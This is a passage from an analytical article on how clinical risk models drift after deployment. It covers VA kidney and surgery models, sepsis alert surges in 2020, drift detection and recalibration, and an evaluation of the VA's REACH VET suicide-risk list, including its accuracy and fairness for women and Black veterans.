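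A silent run could not have shown the buyer whether patients would live longer, because a hidden score doesn't change anyone's care. Neither 2026 study of the new version was designed to measure survival either. If a hospital has run the test on its own wards, it can know roughly how many cases the new version will catch and how many false alarms it will cause once switched on. To learn whether the alerts save lives, the hospital would have to keep a comparison group after switching them on, as MetroHealth did.

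## Kidney-injury and sepsis models whose estimates drifted

After a hospital tests a model on its own wards, the patients, treatments and record software keep changing, while the model's formula usually stays the same. Researchers at Vanderbilt University used the VA's records to study how accurate a model's estimates remain as these changes occur, and whether some kinds of model stay accurate longer than others.

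### Seven models followed for nine years

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) used 2003 admissions to VA hospitals across the country to build seven models that predict acute kidney injury beginning during a hospital stay. Some were regressions, like Epic's first sepsis model. Others used machine learning, including a neural network and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They then applied every model to admissions from each of the next nine years. Because all seven models were built on the same patients' data, differences in how their estimates drifted had to come from the modeling method.

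Discrimination held up in every model, with the AUC staying at roughly 0.75 throughout, according to Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. An overseer who tracked only the AUC would have seen nothing wrong. But calibration worsened in all seven models, each of which predicted more kidney injuries than occurred. Over the period, the share of admissions with an injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that kept predicting 7.7% on average would have been predicting about 24% too many injuries by the end.

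The random forest and the neural network drifted least. Their overprediction stayed small and fairly stable, while the regressions' overprediction grew over the years. The two models' estimates also remained accurate for a larger share of admissions. But when Sharon Davis repeated the comparison for death within 30 days of admission in her thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), one of the regressions, which used a penalty to keep its weights small, drifted about as little as the random forest. Davis concluded that every type of model needs checking, and that regressions need it more often.

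### Four causes

The falling injury rate was the main cause of the overprediction in the VA. If an event becomes rarer for reasons that none of the model's inputs capture, every patient's estimate is too high.

The case mix also changed, as patients admitted to VA hospitals became older and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer. Such a change makes a model's estimates less accurate when the formula fits some group badly and that group grows. If the formula is right for each kind of patient, predicted events rise along with actual ones as the population becomes sicker. Flexible methods can fit small groups better, which may be why Davis found the random forest and neural network less sensitive to case mix in the mortality models.

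New treatments can change how strongly a risk factor is linked to the outcome. If doctors get better at protecting the kidneys of diabetic patients, diabetes should count for less than it did in 2003, but the formula still gives it the old weight. In the VA data, the calibration of the seven models diverged when such links changed. EuroSCORE, a formula for the risk of dying in the hospital after heart surgery, drifted further from observed deaths over a decade. In Great Britain and Ireland, it predicted an average risk of 5.6% in 2001, when 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Van Calster and colleagues report that its AUC showed no systematic decline. Anesthesia and aftercare had improved, which lowered the death rate, and surgeons may have become more willing to operate on high-risk patients, which would raise the average predicted risk. A program whose own care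 prevents events can also make observed risk fall below predicted risk.

Estimates can also go wrong when neither the patients nor their care has changed. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, point to revised diagnosis codes and software updates that retire a field in the record. If a model uses a field that staff no longer fill in, it may score every patient as if the condition recorded there were absent. *Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of several clinical AI systems after deployment, found that missing inputs, late data and changes in which inputs were available tracked the loss of calibration more closely than demographics or event rates did, and often preceded it.

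That seems to conflict with the VA result, but the two kinds of study probably detect different faults. Stored records include laboratory results that would have arrived too late for a live model to use in its score. The VA studies may therefore understate how often data problems impair a model in daily use.

### How to measure drift

The simplest measure is the observed-to-expected ratio (O:E), the number of events that occurred divided by the number the model predicted. A ratio of 1 means the predicted total was correct. EuroSCORE's ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.37 in ten years.

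Two further measures come from a regression of the outcomes on the predictions. The regression uses the logit of each predicted risk p, which is the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)):

logit(observed risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk).

The calibration slope, b, should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. The calibration intercept, a, should be 0. Statisticians often estimate it with b fixed at 1, so that a negative value means the predictions are too high overall and a positive value means they are too low.

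Suppose a hospital flags every patient with a predicted risk of at least 10%, and its model is perfectly calibrated. Then new record software starts importing old diagnoses from outside clinics. The patients are no sicker than before, but their records list more conditions. Suppose, for simplicity, that this doubles every patient's predicted odds.

| Patients | Events | Predicted risk before | Predicted risk after |
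|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 16 | 2% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 6 | 6% | 11.3% |
| 100 | 28 | 28% | 43.8% |

The change leaves the order of the patients the same, so the AUC stays at 0.78. The number of flagged patients rises from 100 to 200 because the middle group has crossed the threshold. Of the 100 extra flags, 6 are true cases and 94 are false alarms, so the PPV falls from 28% to 17%. The model now predicts 86 events but 50 occur, giving an O:E ratio of 0.58. The intercept is −0.69, or −ln 2.

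The slope in this example is still exactly 1, so it would give no warning. *Validation of clinical prediction models* (2020) cautions against relying on the slope for this reason, and found that 17 of 33 papers used it as their only measure of calibration. The O:E ratio can also miss errors. If a model gives 100 patients a risk of 90% and another 100 a risk of 10%, it predicts 100 events. If 75 events occur in the high-risk group and 25 in the low-risk group, the ratio is 1 even though both estimates are off by 15 percentage points. The slope in that case is 0.5, which does reveal the error. An overseer needs both measures, and preferably a plot of the whole calibration curve.

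The VA's list for suicide prevention is set by rank, so doubling everyone's odds would not lengthen it. But the model's coefficients stayed fixed from 2017 to 2025, and outdated coefficients could have put the wrong veterans on the list.

### A detector that updates with each patient

Many hospitals rarely check their models. A chief medical informatics officer interviewed for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* recalled that five years earlier nobody had monitored anything, and that the first improvement was to check once a year. An annual check can miss a fault for many months, and it uses staff time on models that still work well. Davis and her colleagues at Vanderbilt designed an automatic alternative, presented in *Detection of calibration drift in clinical prediction models to inform model updating* (2020).

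The detector maintains a calibration curve, which shows the observed risk that currently corresponds to each predicted risk. Whenever a patient's outcome becomes known, the software adjusts the curve slightly to fit that patient better. Recent patients therefore count more than earlier ones, and the curve follows the model's current performance. A separate rule controls the size of each adjustment so that the curve does not jump at every event or lag far behind.

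For each new patient, the software then measures the gap between the model's prediction and the curve. These gaps go into an adaptive window, a stretch of recent data whose length can change. The software repeatedly splits the window into an older and a newer part and compares the average gap in each. For example, if the gap averages 1 percentage point among the older 4,000 patients and 2.5 points among the newest 1,000, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference, the detector signals drift and discards the older part. While the gaps remain stable, the window grows, and the detector can pick up smaller differences. The Vanderbilt version signals drift only when calibration has worsened.

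After a signal, the shortened window provides the data for repairing the model. A statistical test compares several options, including leaving the model unchanged, and recommends the simplest one that does not sacrifice performance.

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, ran the detector on 1.74 million operations in VA facilities. They built three models from the 2013 operations to predict death, pneumonia and unplanned readmission within 30 days, then replayed the years 2014 to 2023. The detector led to two recalibrations of the death model (2014 and 2018), four of the pneumonia model (2014, 2016 and twice in 2020) and six of the readmission model (twice in 2014, once each in 2017 and 2018, and twice in 2020). The 2020 updates coincided with unusual outcome rates early in the pandemic. The 2014 updates may have had less to do with drift. The pneumonia model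 already had an observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio of 0.92 on held-out patients from 2013, so its 2014 recalibration may have corrected an initial fault.

It is hard to say how late the detector was in these cases, because nobody knows when drift began in real data. In the 2020 paper's simulations, where the researchers set the day of onset, the detector found the drift accurately, and the windows it returned contained mostly patients from after that day. But no detector of this type can signal before outcomes arrive, which takes 30 days for these models, or before enough events have accumulated. If a model predicts 100 events and 80 occur, the shortfall is about twice what chance would typically produce, so detecting an overprediction of this size takes roughly 100 predicted events. The VA cohort had about 130 deaths a month, so a national monitor could detect it within about two months. A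 single hospital that expects 50 events a year would need two years.

Another advantage of a national monitor is that one repair serves every site. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* reports that in an earlier VA study by Davis's group, on kidney injury after cardiac catheterization, the same approach kept a model well calibrated for six years with one retraining and two recalibrations, while the original version overpredicted. Anyone setting a fixed schedule would have to guess when such repairs are due, and the right timing for one model can be wrong for another. The editorial *Surfacing best practices for AI software development and integration in healthcare* reports that two models in live use at Vanderbilt, one for readmission and one for suicidal behavior, drifted in different ways.

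### Spring 2020

The VA's kidney models drifted over years, but the output of Epic's first sepsis model changed within weeks in the spring of 2020. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts in four health systems, in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri, before and after each system admitted its first COVID-19 patient. They used a threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

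Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients on an average day, and 953 of them (9%) set off an alert. Three weeks after it, the daily number of patients had fallen by 35% to 6,634, but the number who set off an alert had risen by 43% to 1,363 (21%). Two weeks later the hospitals were getting 1,504 alerts a day.

The percentage rose partly because hospitals had canceled elective surgery, which kept healthier patients away. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the percentage only to 14%. The rest of the rise must have come from sicker patients, or from the model reacting to COVID-19 as if it were bacterial sepsis.

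The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses had reported too many of them. This became a standard example of a model failing after its patients changed. Davis's group, for example, wrote in its 2025 surgery paper that the pandemic had disrupted the model's performance. Wong and colleagues were more careful. They found that the alert burden per patient more than doubled, but they did not test whether the model's estimates had become less accurate. More than a quarter of patients hospitalized in the first wave died or needed intensive care, so many of the alerts may have been for patients in real danger.

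Michigan had good reason to pause the model even without an answer to that question. Nurses had far more alerts to deal with during an emergency, and hospitals had designed their response to alerts for bacterial infections. The hospital also lost little by pausing the model, which in the later validation flagged only about a fifth of the sepsis patients whom clinicians were late in treating.

Counting alerts could have revealed the surge before the nurses complained. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients with an alert stayed between 9% and 10%. It rose to 11% in the second week of the pandemic, 15% in the third and 21% in the fourth. These are averages over all 24 hospitals, but a weekly chart with a limit of, say, 12% would have shown the problem about a week before Michigan's pause. The chart requires only the number of alerts and the number of patients,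 not diagnoses or outcomes. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that even well-resourced hospitals have limited capacity to respond to alerts, and that hospitals need a way to anticipate such surges.

### A slower rise at a German hospital

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) found no surge in alerts during the pandemic at two German hospitals, a community hospital in Nürtingen and a heart and diabetes center in Bad Oeynhausen. The researchers, several of them from the vendor Dedalus HealthCare, trained models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury on records from earlier years and tested them on records from 2018 or 2019 through 2021. The AUCs did not change significantly. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium in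 Nürtingen, and slightly for sepsis in Bad Oeynhausen, but not for kidney injury at either hospital.

The stable kidney models covered only three or four years, compared with nine in the VA studies, so their results do not necessarily contradict the VA's. The researchers suggest that kidney injury also differed from sepsis and delirium because they defined it by laboratory values, which mean the same from year to year, and defined the other two by hospital discharge codes, which change with coding policy. Some of the calibration shift may therefore reflect changes in how outcomes were recorded rather than in patients' risk.

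The yearly alert rates in Nürtingen are less reassuring than the study's conclusion. The share of patients with a sepsis alert rose every year, from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although 1.7% of patients had sepsis in both years. That 45% increase is about the same as the increase in daily alerts in the American hospitals, but it took three years and began before the pandemic. The researchers link it to the growing number of observations in each patient's record, a documentation change similar to the one in the worked example. Even if the model had caught every case, its PPV could not have exceeded 14% in 2018 or 10% in 2021.

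The researchers nevertheless concluded that the models were as useful as before, because the net benefit had not changed significantly. This result depends largely on the threshold they chose. The sepsis model flagged patients in Nürtingen at a predicted risk of about 2.7%, and at that threshold a false alarm has only one thirty-sixth the weight of a true case in the net benefit calculation. Five extra false alarms per 100 patients therefore lower the net benefit by just 0.14 per 100, which is hard to detect statistically, although a nurse would certainly notice having to answer 45% more alerts. The study used old records, so no staff responded to the alerts, and it could not show whether they would have started to ignore them.

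### Detecting a change before outcomes are known

Alert counts are one kind of label-free check, meaning a check that does not use the outcome, or label. The software compares the inputs or scores of recent patients with those from a reference period and signals when they differ by more than chance would explain. This is valuable when the outcome takes months to appear or depends on slow chart review. Subasri and colleagues (2025) studied label-free detection in Toronto hospitals. According to the 2026 review *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, they linked it to two remedies: adapting an existing model to new data, and training it further whenever the monitor detected a shift.

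Label-free checks are good at catching broken data feeds, which *Validation is not enough* found to precede many losses of calibration. They would also have caught the American alert surge, but they would probably have missed part of the VA's kidney drift. If doctors prevent more kidney injuries among patients whose records look the same as before, the inputs do not change, and only counting the injuries can show that the estimates are now too high. Label-free checks can also raise false alarms. When a hospital opens a maternity ward, its inputs will shift a lot, even if the model remains accurate for everyone it scores. A label-free signal is therefore a reason to investigate, but outcomes are still needed to tell whether the estimates are wrong.

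### Repairing the model

The right repair depends on the cause. If a software update has emptied a field, someone should reconnect it. Recalibrating the model instead would correct the average prediction, but patients whose condition is no longer recorded would still get scores that were too low. Davis, Embí and Matheny advise teams to watch for such planned changes so that they can adapt a model before the update rather than after complaints.

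If the event rate or the care has changed, the smallest repair is to correct the intercept by adding the same number to every patient's logit. In the worked example, subtracting 0.69 restores all the original estimates. Linear recalibration also corrects the slope, and flexible recalibration allows the correction to follow a curve. Intercept correction and linear recalibration normally keep the patients in the same order, so they cannot improve a ranking that has become worse. Refitting re-estimates all the weights from recent data and can improve the ranking. A new model can also use new inputs, but then the hospital has to repeat the local testing and choose a new threshold.

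More extensive updates need more data and often perform no better than simpler ones. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that any regular updating was better than none, but that refitting never outperformed recalibration and often needed far more patients to match it. Refitting can overfit when recent events are few, which is why, according to *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, it is seldom the first choice in clinical use. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang reached a similar result for suicide attempts, which are closer to the VA's concerns. Correcting the intercept was more reliable than refitting when current outcome data were limited and predictions were mainly too high or too low overall.

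Updating can also make a sound model worse. In the simulations in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, when the event rate was constant, the models that researchers kept updating ended up less well calibrated than the one they left unchanged. When the event rate changed, the unchanged model's calibration steadily worsened. This favors updating when there is evidence of drift over updating on a fixed schedule, although the two approaches can differ little during rapid change. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, researchers in New York checked COVID-19 survival models after every 500 patients, using the latest 2,000, and updated them only if the calibration error exceeded a set limit. The updated models outperformed their original versions throughout the waves of the pandemic.

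Retraining carries a special risk once a model is in use, because the new data include patients whose outcomes were changed by care the model triggered. Akhil Vaid of Mount Sinai in New York and his colleagues simulated this with 130,000 intensive care admissions. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) reported that, after retraining, a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of patients without the event whom it correctly left unflagged.

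Even a successful recalibration can reduce the number of cases a program finds. In the worked example, it reduces the number of flagged patients from 200 to 100 and the sensitivity from 68% to 56%, since six of the cases had been flagged only because their estimates were inflated. The sensitivity of the VA's readmission model had also risen as its estimates drifted, and the updates restored its calibration and overall accuracy but lowered its sensitivity below its 2013 level. A team that recalibrates a model with a fixed probability cutoff should therefore reconsider the cutoff at the same time and tell clinicians that the number of alerts will change.

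The benefits of an update may also be uneven. Men had 91% of the operations in the VA study, so an update that improved the average mostly improved the estimates for men. The original pneumonia model's calibration had worsened for men but not for women, which narrowed the difference between them. The updates widened it again by helping men more. The model's accuracy had also fallen further for Black patients than for White patients, and updating improved it for both groups but did not close the gap. Davis and colleagues set their detector to monitor only the whole population, as most monitoring does, so it could not detect a problem confined to one group. Monitoring each group separately would solve this for large groups. The smallest groups have too few events for a separate check, even in the VA's national data, so the study compared only Black and White patients.

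## The VA suicide-risk list: whom the model selects and misses

Every month since 2017, REACH VET's suicide-risk model has given VA staff the names of the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk at each facility, about 6,700 veterans a month nationwide. The VA kidney and surgery models, by contrast, ran on old records, and no clinician acted on their estimates.

### From 381 variables to 61

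Researchers at the VA and the National Institute of Mental Health began building the model in 2013. According to McCarthy's *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a set of slides from the VA's suicide prevention office, they collected monthly records from 2009 to 2011 for every VA patient who died by suicide and for 1% of those who survived the month. They then fitted a logistic regression with 381 variables. When they ranked patients by its predictions, the suicide rate in the top 0.1% was about 30 times the average.

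The full model was hard to compute every month, so the VA brought in Ronald Kessler of Harvard Medical School to help shrink it. The team first added variables one at a time, testing each version on patients they had held back, to find how many to keep. They then used a penalized regression to choose which ones. This method penalizes weights, so a variable that adds little to the others gets a weight of zero and drops out. Kessler explained in Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* that as a model gains variables, its accuracy rises, levels off and eventually falls. The 61 variables that remained predicted suicide as well as the original 381, or slightly better.

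Many of the 61 variables are what a psychiatrist would expect, such as suicide attempts in the past 1, 6 and 18 months, depression, psychiatric admissions and prescriptions for sedatives. The list that GAO published also includes some that look odd, such as arthritis, lupus, a statin prescription and the number of days a patient used outpatient care in a single month almost two years earlier. The model uses these variables because they improve its predictions, and they need not cause suicide. When two variables carry much the same information, a penalized regression may keep only one of them, and the VA warned against concluding that an excluded diagnosis, such as bipolar II disorder, does not predict suicide.

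### Why the threshold is a rank

The VA selects patients by rank rather than by a cutoff in their probability of suicide. A cutoff would have required trustworthy probabilities, which are hard to get from a sample that includes every death but only 1% of survivors. A regression fitted to such a sample overstates everyone's odds about a hundredfold unless the developers correct for it, but the order of the patients is unaffected. Ranking also keeps the workload predictable. With 140 facilities, the average list has about 45 names, and a coordinator knows roughly how many to expect next month.

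The list does not get longer when veterans' risk rises, so counting flags would never reveal the increase, although it could have revealed the surge in sepsis alerts in 2020.

Ranking within each facility also creates a fairness problem. Imagine two facilities with 30,000 patients each, so that each lists 30 veterans. At the first, which runs a large program for homeless veterans, 50 patients have a predicted risk above a worrying level. At the second, only 10 do. The first facility leaves 20 of these high-risk patients off its list, while the second lists 20 veterans below that level. A single national cutoff at that level would treat veterans with the same predicted risk the same way, but it would give the first facility five times as many cases as the second.

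The local rule doesn't equalize workloads either, because it bases the number of names on the number of patients rather than staff. Suicide prevention coordinators told Government Executive that some had much larger caseloads than others, and that large caseloads and small teams made it harder to follow up with veterans who did not respond.

### 3.4 of 179 deaths

For years the VA judged the model mainly by how concentrated suicides were among the patients it ranked highest. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction*, calculated standard measures of accuracy instead. They used the VA's scripts to score every patient alive at the start of each of five months in 2018, then counted suicides and suicide attempts over the next 30 days.

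In an average month, 179 of 6,277,109 patients died by suicide. The model flagged the 6,276 patients in the top 0.1% of predicted risk, of whom 3.4 died by suicide. Its positive predictive value (PPV) was therefore 0.054%, or one death among about 1,850 flagged patients. The model did not flag 98.1% of the patients who died by suicide.

The PPV looks worse than it is. Even if the model had ranked patients perfectly, the list would have included all 179 veterans who died and 6,097 others, for a PPV of less than 3%. The list's length does not explain the share of deaths missed, because it had room for all 179 people 35 times over. With the length fixed, the PPV and sensitivity both depend on the 3.4 deaths among listed veterans, so they are not evidence of two separate faults. Dividing 3.4 by 6,276 gives the PPV, and dividing it by 179 gives the sensitivity.

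These rates imply that the average facility would have one suicide among listed veterans about every three and a half years. Over the same period, about 50 of its patients who were not on the list would die by suicide. Local staff therefore cannot judge the model from the deaths they see.

The results were better when Harris and colleagues counted both suicide attempts and deaths. They also reported separate figures for veterans involved with the criminal legal system, meaning those whom the VA's justice programs had seen in the past year. This group has one of the highest suicide rates among VA patients.

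| Group and outcome within 30 days | Events a month | Events on the list | PPV | Events missed | Rate on the list compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, suicide | 179 | 3.4 | 0.054% | 98.1% | 19 times |
| All patients, attempt or suicide | 2,236 | 325 | 5.2% | 85.5% | 170 times |
| Legal-involved, suicide | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.1% | 82.4% | 14 times |
| Legal-involved, attempt or suicide | 178 | 50 | 6.8% | 71.9% | 26 times |

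The model's success in predicting suicide attempts may come partly from how the VA learns of them. The VA finds attempts in its own diagnosis codes and incident reports, so it is more likely to record an attempt by a veteran who visits the clinic often. Such veterans are also more likely to be on the list, since many of the model's 61 variables count visits and treatments. Data on deaths come from national death records, which do not depend on whether the veteran was in touch with the VA.

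The lower miss rate for legal-involved veterans also partly reflects how many of them the model flagged. They made up 0.8% of patients but 11.8% of the list, so the model flagged 1.5% of them, 15 times the share of patients overall. Flagging more people in a group catches more of its cases even if the ranking is no better. The share of deaths missed in this group is also very uncertain, and could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 97%.

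Harris and colleagues ranked patients nationally, while the VA ranks them within each facility. If anything, this probably made the model look better, because a national ranking doesn't select lower-risk veterans just because their facility has few high-risk patients. The researchers also had to recompute the 2018 scores, which may differ somewhat from those the coordinators saw. The program was already running and may have prevented some deaths among flagged veterans, though *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* found no association between the program and suicide mortality. These limitations could not plausibly change the 98% figure enough to make it reassuring.

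The low sensitivity also should not have surprised the VA. When the 61-variable model was published in 2017, its reported sensitivity for the top 0.1% was 2.2%, close to the 2018 figure of 1.9%. There is little sign that the model got worse in use.

### What the list adds

The strongest argument for the model is that the alternatives work poorly. On the model's list, 3.4 patients a month died by suicide, while a random list of the same length would include one such death every five or six months. This is the 19-fold concentration of risk shown in the table, although it rests on only about 17 deaths and the true ratio could be anywhere from 12 to 31. Asking patients directly also has limits, as McCarthy reports that 72% of suicides occurred among patients who had screened negative on a standard question about suicidal thoughts.

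A 30-day count also understates these veterans' risk. In the data used to develop the first model, the top 0.1% died by suicide at a rate of 1,079 per 100,000 a year, or about 1 in 93. The Harris figures imply about 1 in 150. Most doctors would want to know that a patient was in such a group, particularly if the only follow-up was a record review and a phone call.

The VA intended the list to supplement the work of clinicians, who screen patients for suicidal thoughts and can put a high-risk flag on the record of anyone who worries them. GAO compared those flags with REACH VET's lists from February 2017 to June 2021 and found that 76% of the 98,814 veterans on the lists had no earlier high-risk flag. This is the VA's best evidence that the model adds something to clinical judgement, but it is ambiguous. The model may have identified at-risk patients whom clinicians had overlooked, or it may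 have listed patients whom clinicians knew and did not consider to be in immediate danger. Only about 7% of the veterans without an earlier flag received one later.

Staff accounts support the second reading. Officials at all seven facilities GAO visited said they already knew most of the listed veterans because those veterans were in care. The lists also change slowly. Of 351,234 entries over the whole period, 72% were repeats, and more than 1,400 veterans appeared over 20 times. An average monthly list of about 6,600 names thus had fewer than 1,900 new ones. Slow turnover is expected from a model that looks back over two years of records, but it means each coordinator sees few new names.

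One official told GAO that the model had also picked out newly diagnosed cancer patients, who were using the hospital heavily for medical treatment but had no contact with mental health staff. The official thought the program helped such veterans the most. VA officials' own unpublished evaluations suggested that the model mainly selects people who already receive the most intensive mental health care. The officials therefore proposed combining the score with signs that a veteran is drifting away from treatment, so that outreach would go to high-risk patients who were not already in regular contact.

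### A wider net

A list of 0.1% of patients misses most suicides, as the model's developers acknowledged in 2015. They wrote that to reduce suicide substantially, the VA would have to reach larger groups at lower but still raised risk, such as the 5% of patients who accounted for 24% of suicides over a year.

Levis, Dimambro and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Veteran suicide decedents that were not classified as high-suicide-risk*, looked up the REACH VET scores of 4,810 VA patients who died by suicide in 2017 or 2018. Only 9.4% had scored in the top 1% in the month before they died. The paper calls the top 1% high-risk, but that group is ten times as large as the one the VA flags. Applying the published shares to the patients and deaths in an average month of 2018 gives a rough idea of what a longer list would involve.

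| Patients flagged | Number a month | Share of suicides | Suicides a month | Flagged patients per suicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 6,300 | 1.9% | 3.4 | 1,850 |
| Top 1% | 63,000 | 9.4% | 17 | 3,700 |
| Top 5% | 314,000 | 24% | 43 | 7,300 |

Expanding the list from the top 0.1% of patients to the top 1% would add about 4,200 patients for each additional death captured. Expanding it from 1% to 5% would add about 9,600. The average facility would have roughly 450 names a month at 1% and over 2,000 at 5%, far too many for a clinician to review each record and call each veteran. A longer list therefore requires a less intensive intervention for the added patients. The developers recognized this and called for trials of several levels of care matched to risk.

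Nearly half (46%) of the suicides that Levis and colleagues studied were among patients whom the model had placed in the lower three quarters of predicted risk. These veterans were more often older and married, had more physical illness and fewer mental health visits, and had more gaps in their records. Because the model relies on records of psychiatric treatment, it has little basis for identifying older patients who have never had any. Of those who died by suicide at 75 or older, fewer than 2% had been in the top 1% of predicted risk, compared with 13% of those aged 18 to 34.

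Better data might help more than a longer list. The same researchers have looked for warning signs in the text of clinicians' notes. They found earlier that using this text, together with separate models for different levels of risk, could make the predictions more accurate. *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients* (Dimambro, Levy and colleagues, 2026) builds on that finding.

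Kessler would instead target recently hospitalized patients. He told Government Executive that the top 0.1% account for 2% to 3% of VA suicides, and that by applying a different model to recently hospitalized patients, the VA would, for the same money, reach "three times as many" of those who die. His proposal has a sound basis, since suicide risk is exceptionally high in the months after a psychiatric admission. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* describes a model built on 391,018 short psychiatric stays in VA hospitals from 2010 to 2013. The 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk accounted for 22% to 32% of the suicides, depending on the length of follow-up, and 1.2% of that group died by suicide within a year.

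That is nearly twice the yearly rate of about 0.65% that the Harris figures imply for the REACH VET list. The comparison is crude, because the data come from different years and REACH VET's list changes every month. Still, these published results support a figure closer to a doubling than a tripling. Kessler was citing ongoing research, which may produce better results. The same money might not cover as many patients, because the hospital model was designed to assign patients to intensive case management, which costs much more than a phone call. Hospital staff also know these patients already, so the change would not address the complaint that the model gives clinicians information they already have. It also could not help veterans who had never been admitted.

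### The dispute over women veterans

In March 2024 the nonprofit Disabled American Veterans criticized the model for using male veterans as its baseline and for leaving out military sexual trauma, the VA's term for sexual assault or harassment during service. About one in three women and one in 50 men tell a VA clinician that they have experienced it. Two months later, an investigation in The Fuller Project's *Artificial Intelligence* reported that the model gave extra weight to veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male", but to no group of women, and that it also left out intimate partner violence. The suicide rate among women veterans had risen 24% between 2020 and 2021, compared with 6% among men.

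The VA's suicide prevention director, Matthew Miller, told The Fuller Project that the agency had considered military sexual trauma and hundreds of other variables, but that military sexual trauma was not among the strongest predictors. He said that divorce and the death of a spouse predicted suicide in men but not in women. A VA official said in Nextgov/FCW's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024) that the model gives priority only to those at the highest risk, although being male raises the score.

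Miller's explanation is probably true, but it doesn't answer the criticism. The developers chose variables by how much they improved prediction across all patients, and the great majority of VA patients are men, so a variable can matter a great deal for women and still barely improve overall prediction. Underreporting makes this worse, as Naomi Mathis of Disabled American Veterans pointed out. If many survivors haven't told their clinicians, the records list them as patients without trauma, which shrinks the measured difference between the groups.

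Male veterans die by suicide at a higher rate than female veterans, so a model can score men higher without being in error. A model that ignored sex would tend to overestimate women's risk and underestimate men's. The makeup of the list cannot show whether the model misses a larger share of the women who die by suicide than of the men, which is the comparison that matters. According to *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, women were 7.0% of the patients ranked in the top 0.1% in 2017 and 2018, and 7.5% of those ranked just below. Women are a larger share of VA patients, perhaps 12% today, but one would expect fewer of them on the list because their suicide rate is lower.

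The VA said it had tested whether the model estimated risk fairly across demographic groups, but it did not give Nextgov/FCW the results, and it declined to give The Fuller Project data on the veterans the model had flagged. There may be too few deaths to compare the model's sensitivity for women and men precisely. If women account for 7% of the suicides among veterans on the list, that is about three a year nationwide, so the VA would need many years of data. Attempts are far more common, and the same share would be about 23 attempts by women a month, enough for a useful comparison within a year.

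The evidence of a racial gap is clearer. Among the suicides Levis and colleagues examined, 10.1% of the White veterans, 7.2% of the Native American and Pacific Islander veterans and 5.9% of the Black veterans had been in the top 1%. Race was one of the 61 variables, and Miller said that being a White man was especially predictive. A Black veteran could therefore score lower than a White veteran with an otherwise identical record. The race variable may not explain the whole gap, because patients with low scores also used fewer mental health services and had more missing data.

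### A model tailored to one group

Advocates for women wanted the VA to add risk factors specific to women, and in September 2024 Senator Jon Tester introduced a bill that would have required it. VA researchers tried a similar remedy for legal-involved veterans, with discouraging results. In *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025) re-estimated the old model's weights on data from five months of 2021, this time to predict suicide attempts and deaths together. They fitted one version to all patients and another to legal-involved veterans alone, then compared how well the two worked for legal-involved veterans when each flagged about 672 of them a month.

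The version for all patients had a PPV of 11.7% and missed 55.1% of the events. The tailored version had a PPV of 12.4% and missed 52.7%. The difference amounts to about five more people a month and was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers then added four predictors that clinicians had suggested: family discord, severe pain, a positive suicide screen and a past attempt that caused injury. The PPV fell to 12.1%. Adding only an indicator of legal involvement to the model had made no difference either.

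The paper nevertheless describes the retraining as an improvement, which its results do not establish. The results also overstate how well each version would perform on new patients, because the researchers tested it on the same patients they had used to fit it. A tailored model is more prone to overfitting because it is fit to fewer patients, so its small lead might disappear on new ones.

Both retrained versions did much better than the original weights, which had given a PPV of 6.8% and missed 71.9% of events in this group in 2018. Some of the gain must come from testing the models on the data used to fit them, and the two studies also defined legal involvement differently. But the original model was trained only on deaths, and attempts provide far more examples. Meerwijk and colleagues argue that predicting attempts is also more humane, since people who survive one live with stigma, injuries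 and a greater risk of later suicide. The drawback is that a model trained this way learns mostly about attempts. Fewer than 10 of the veterans it flagged each month died by suicide.

Predictors specific to women might still improve the model, since sexual trauma could add information that the existing variables lack. But the result shows that a risk factor can be real and well known to clinicians without improving a model that already includes past attempts, diagnoses and treatment.

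### Version 2.0

The VA replaced the model in June 2025. According to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk*, the new version includes military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence and no longer uses race or ethnicity. While developing it, the VA also considered pregnancy and several conditions that affect women, including endometriosis, fibroids and ovarian cysts.

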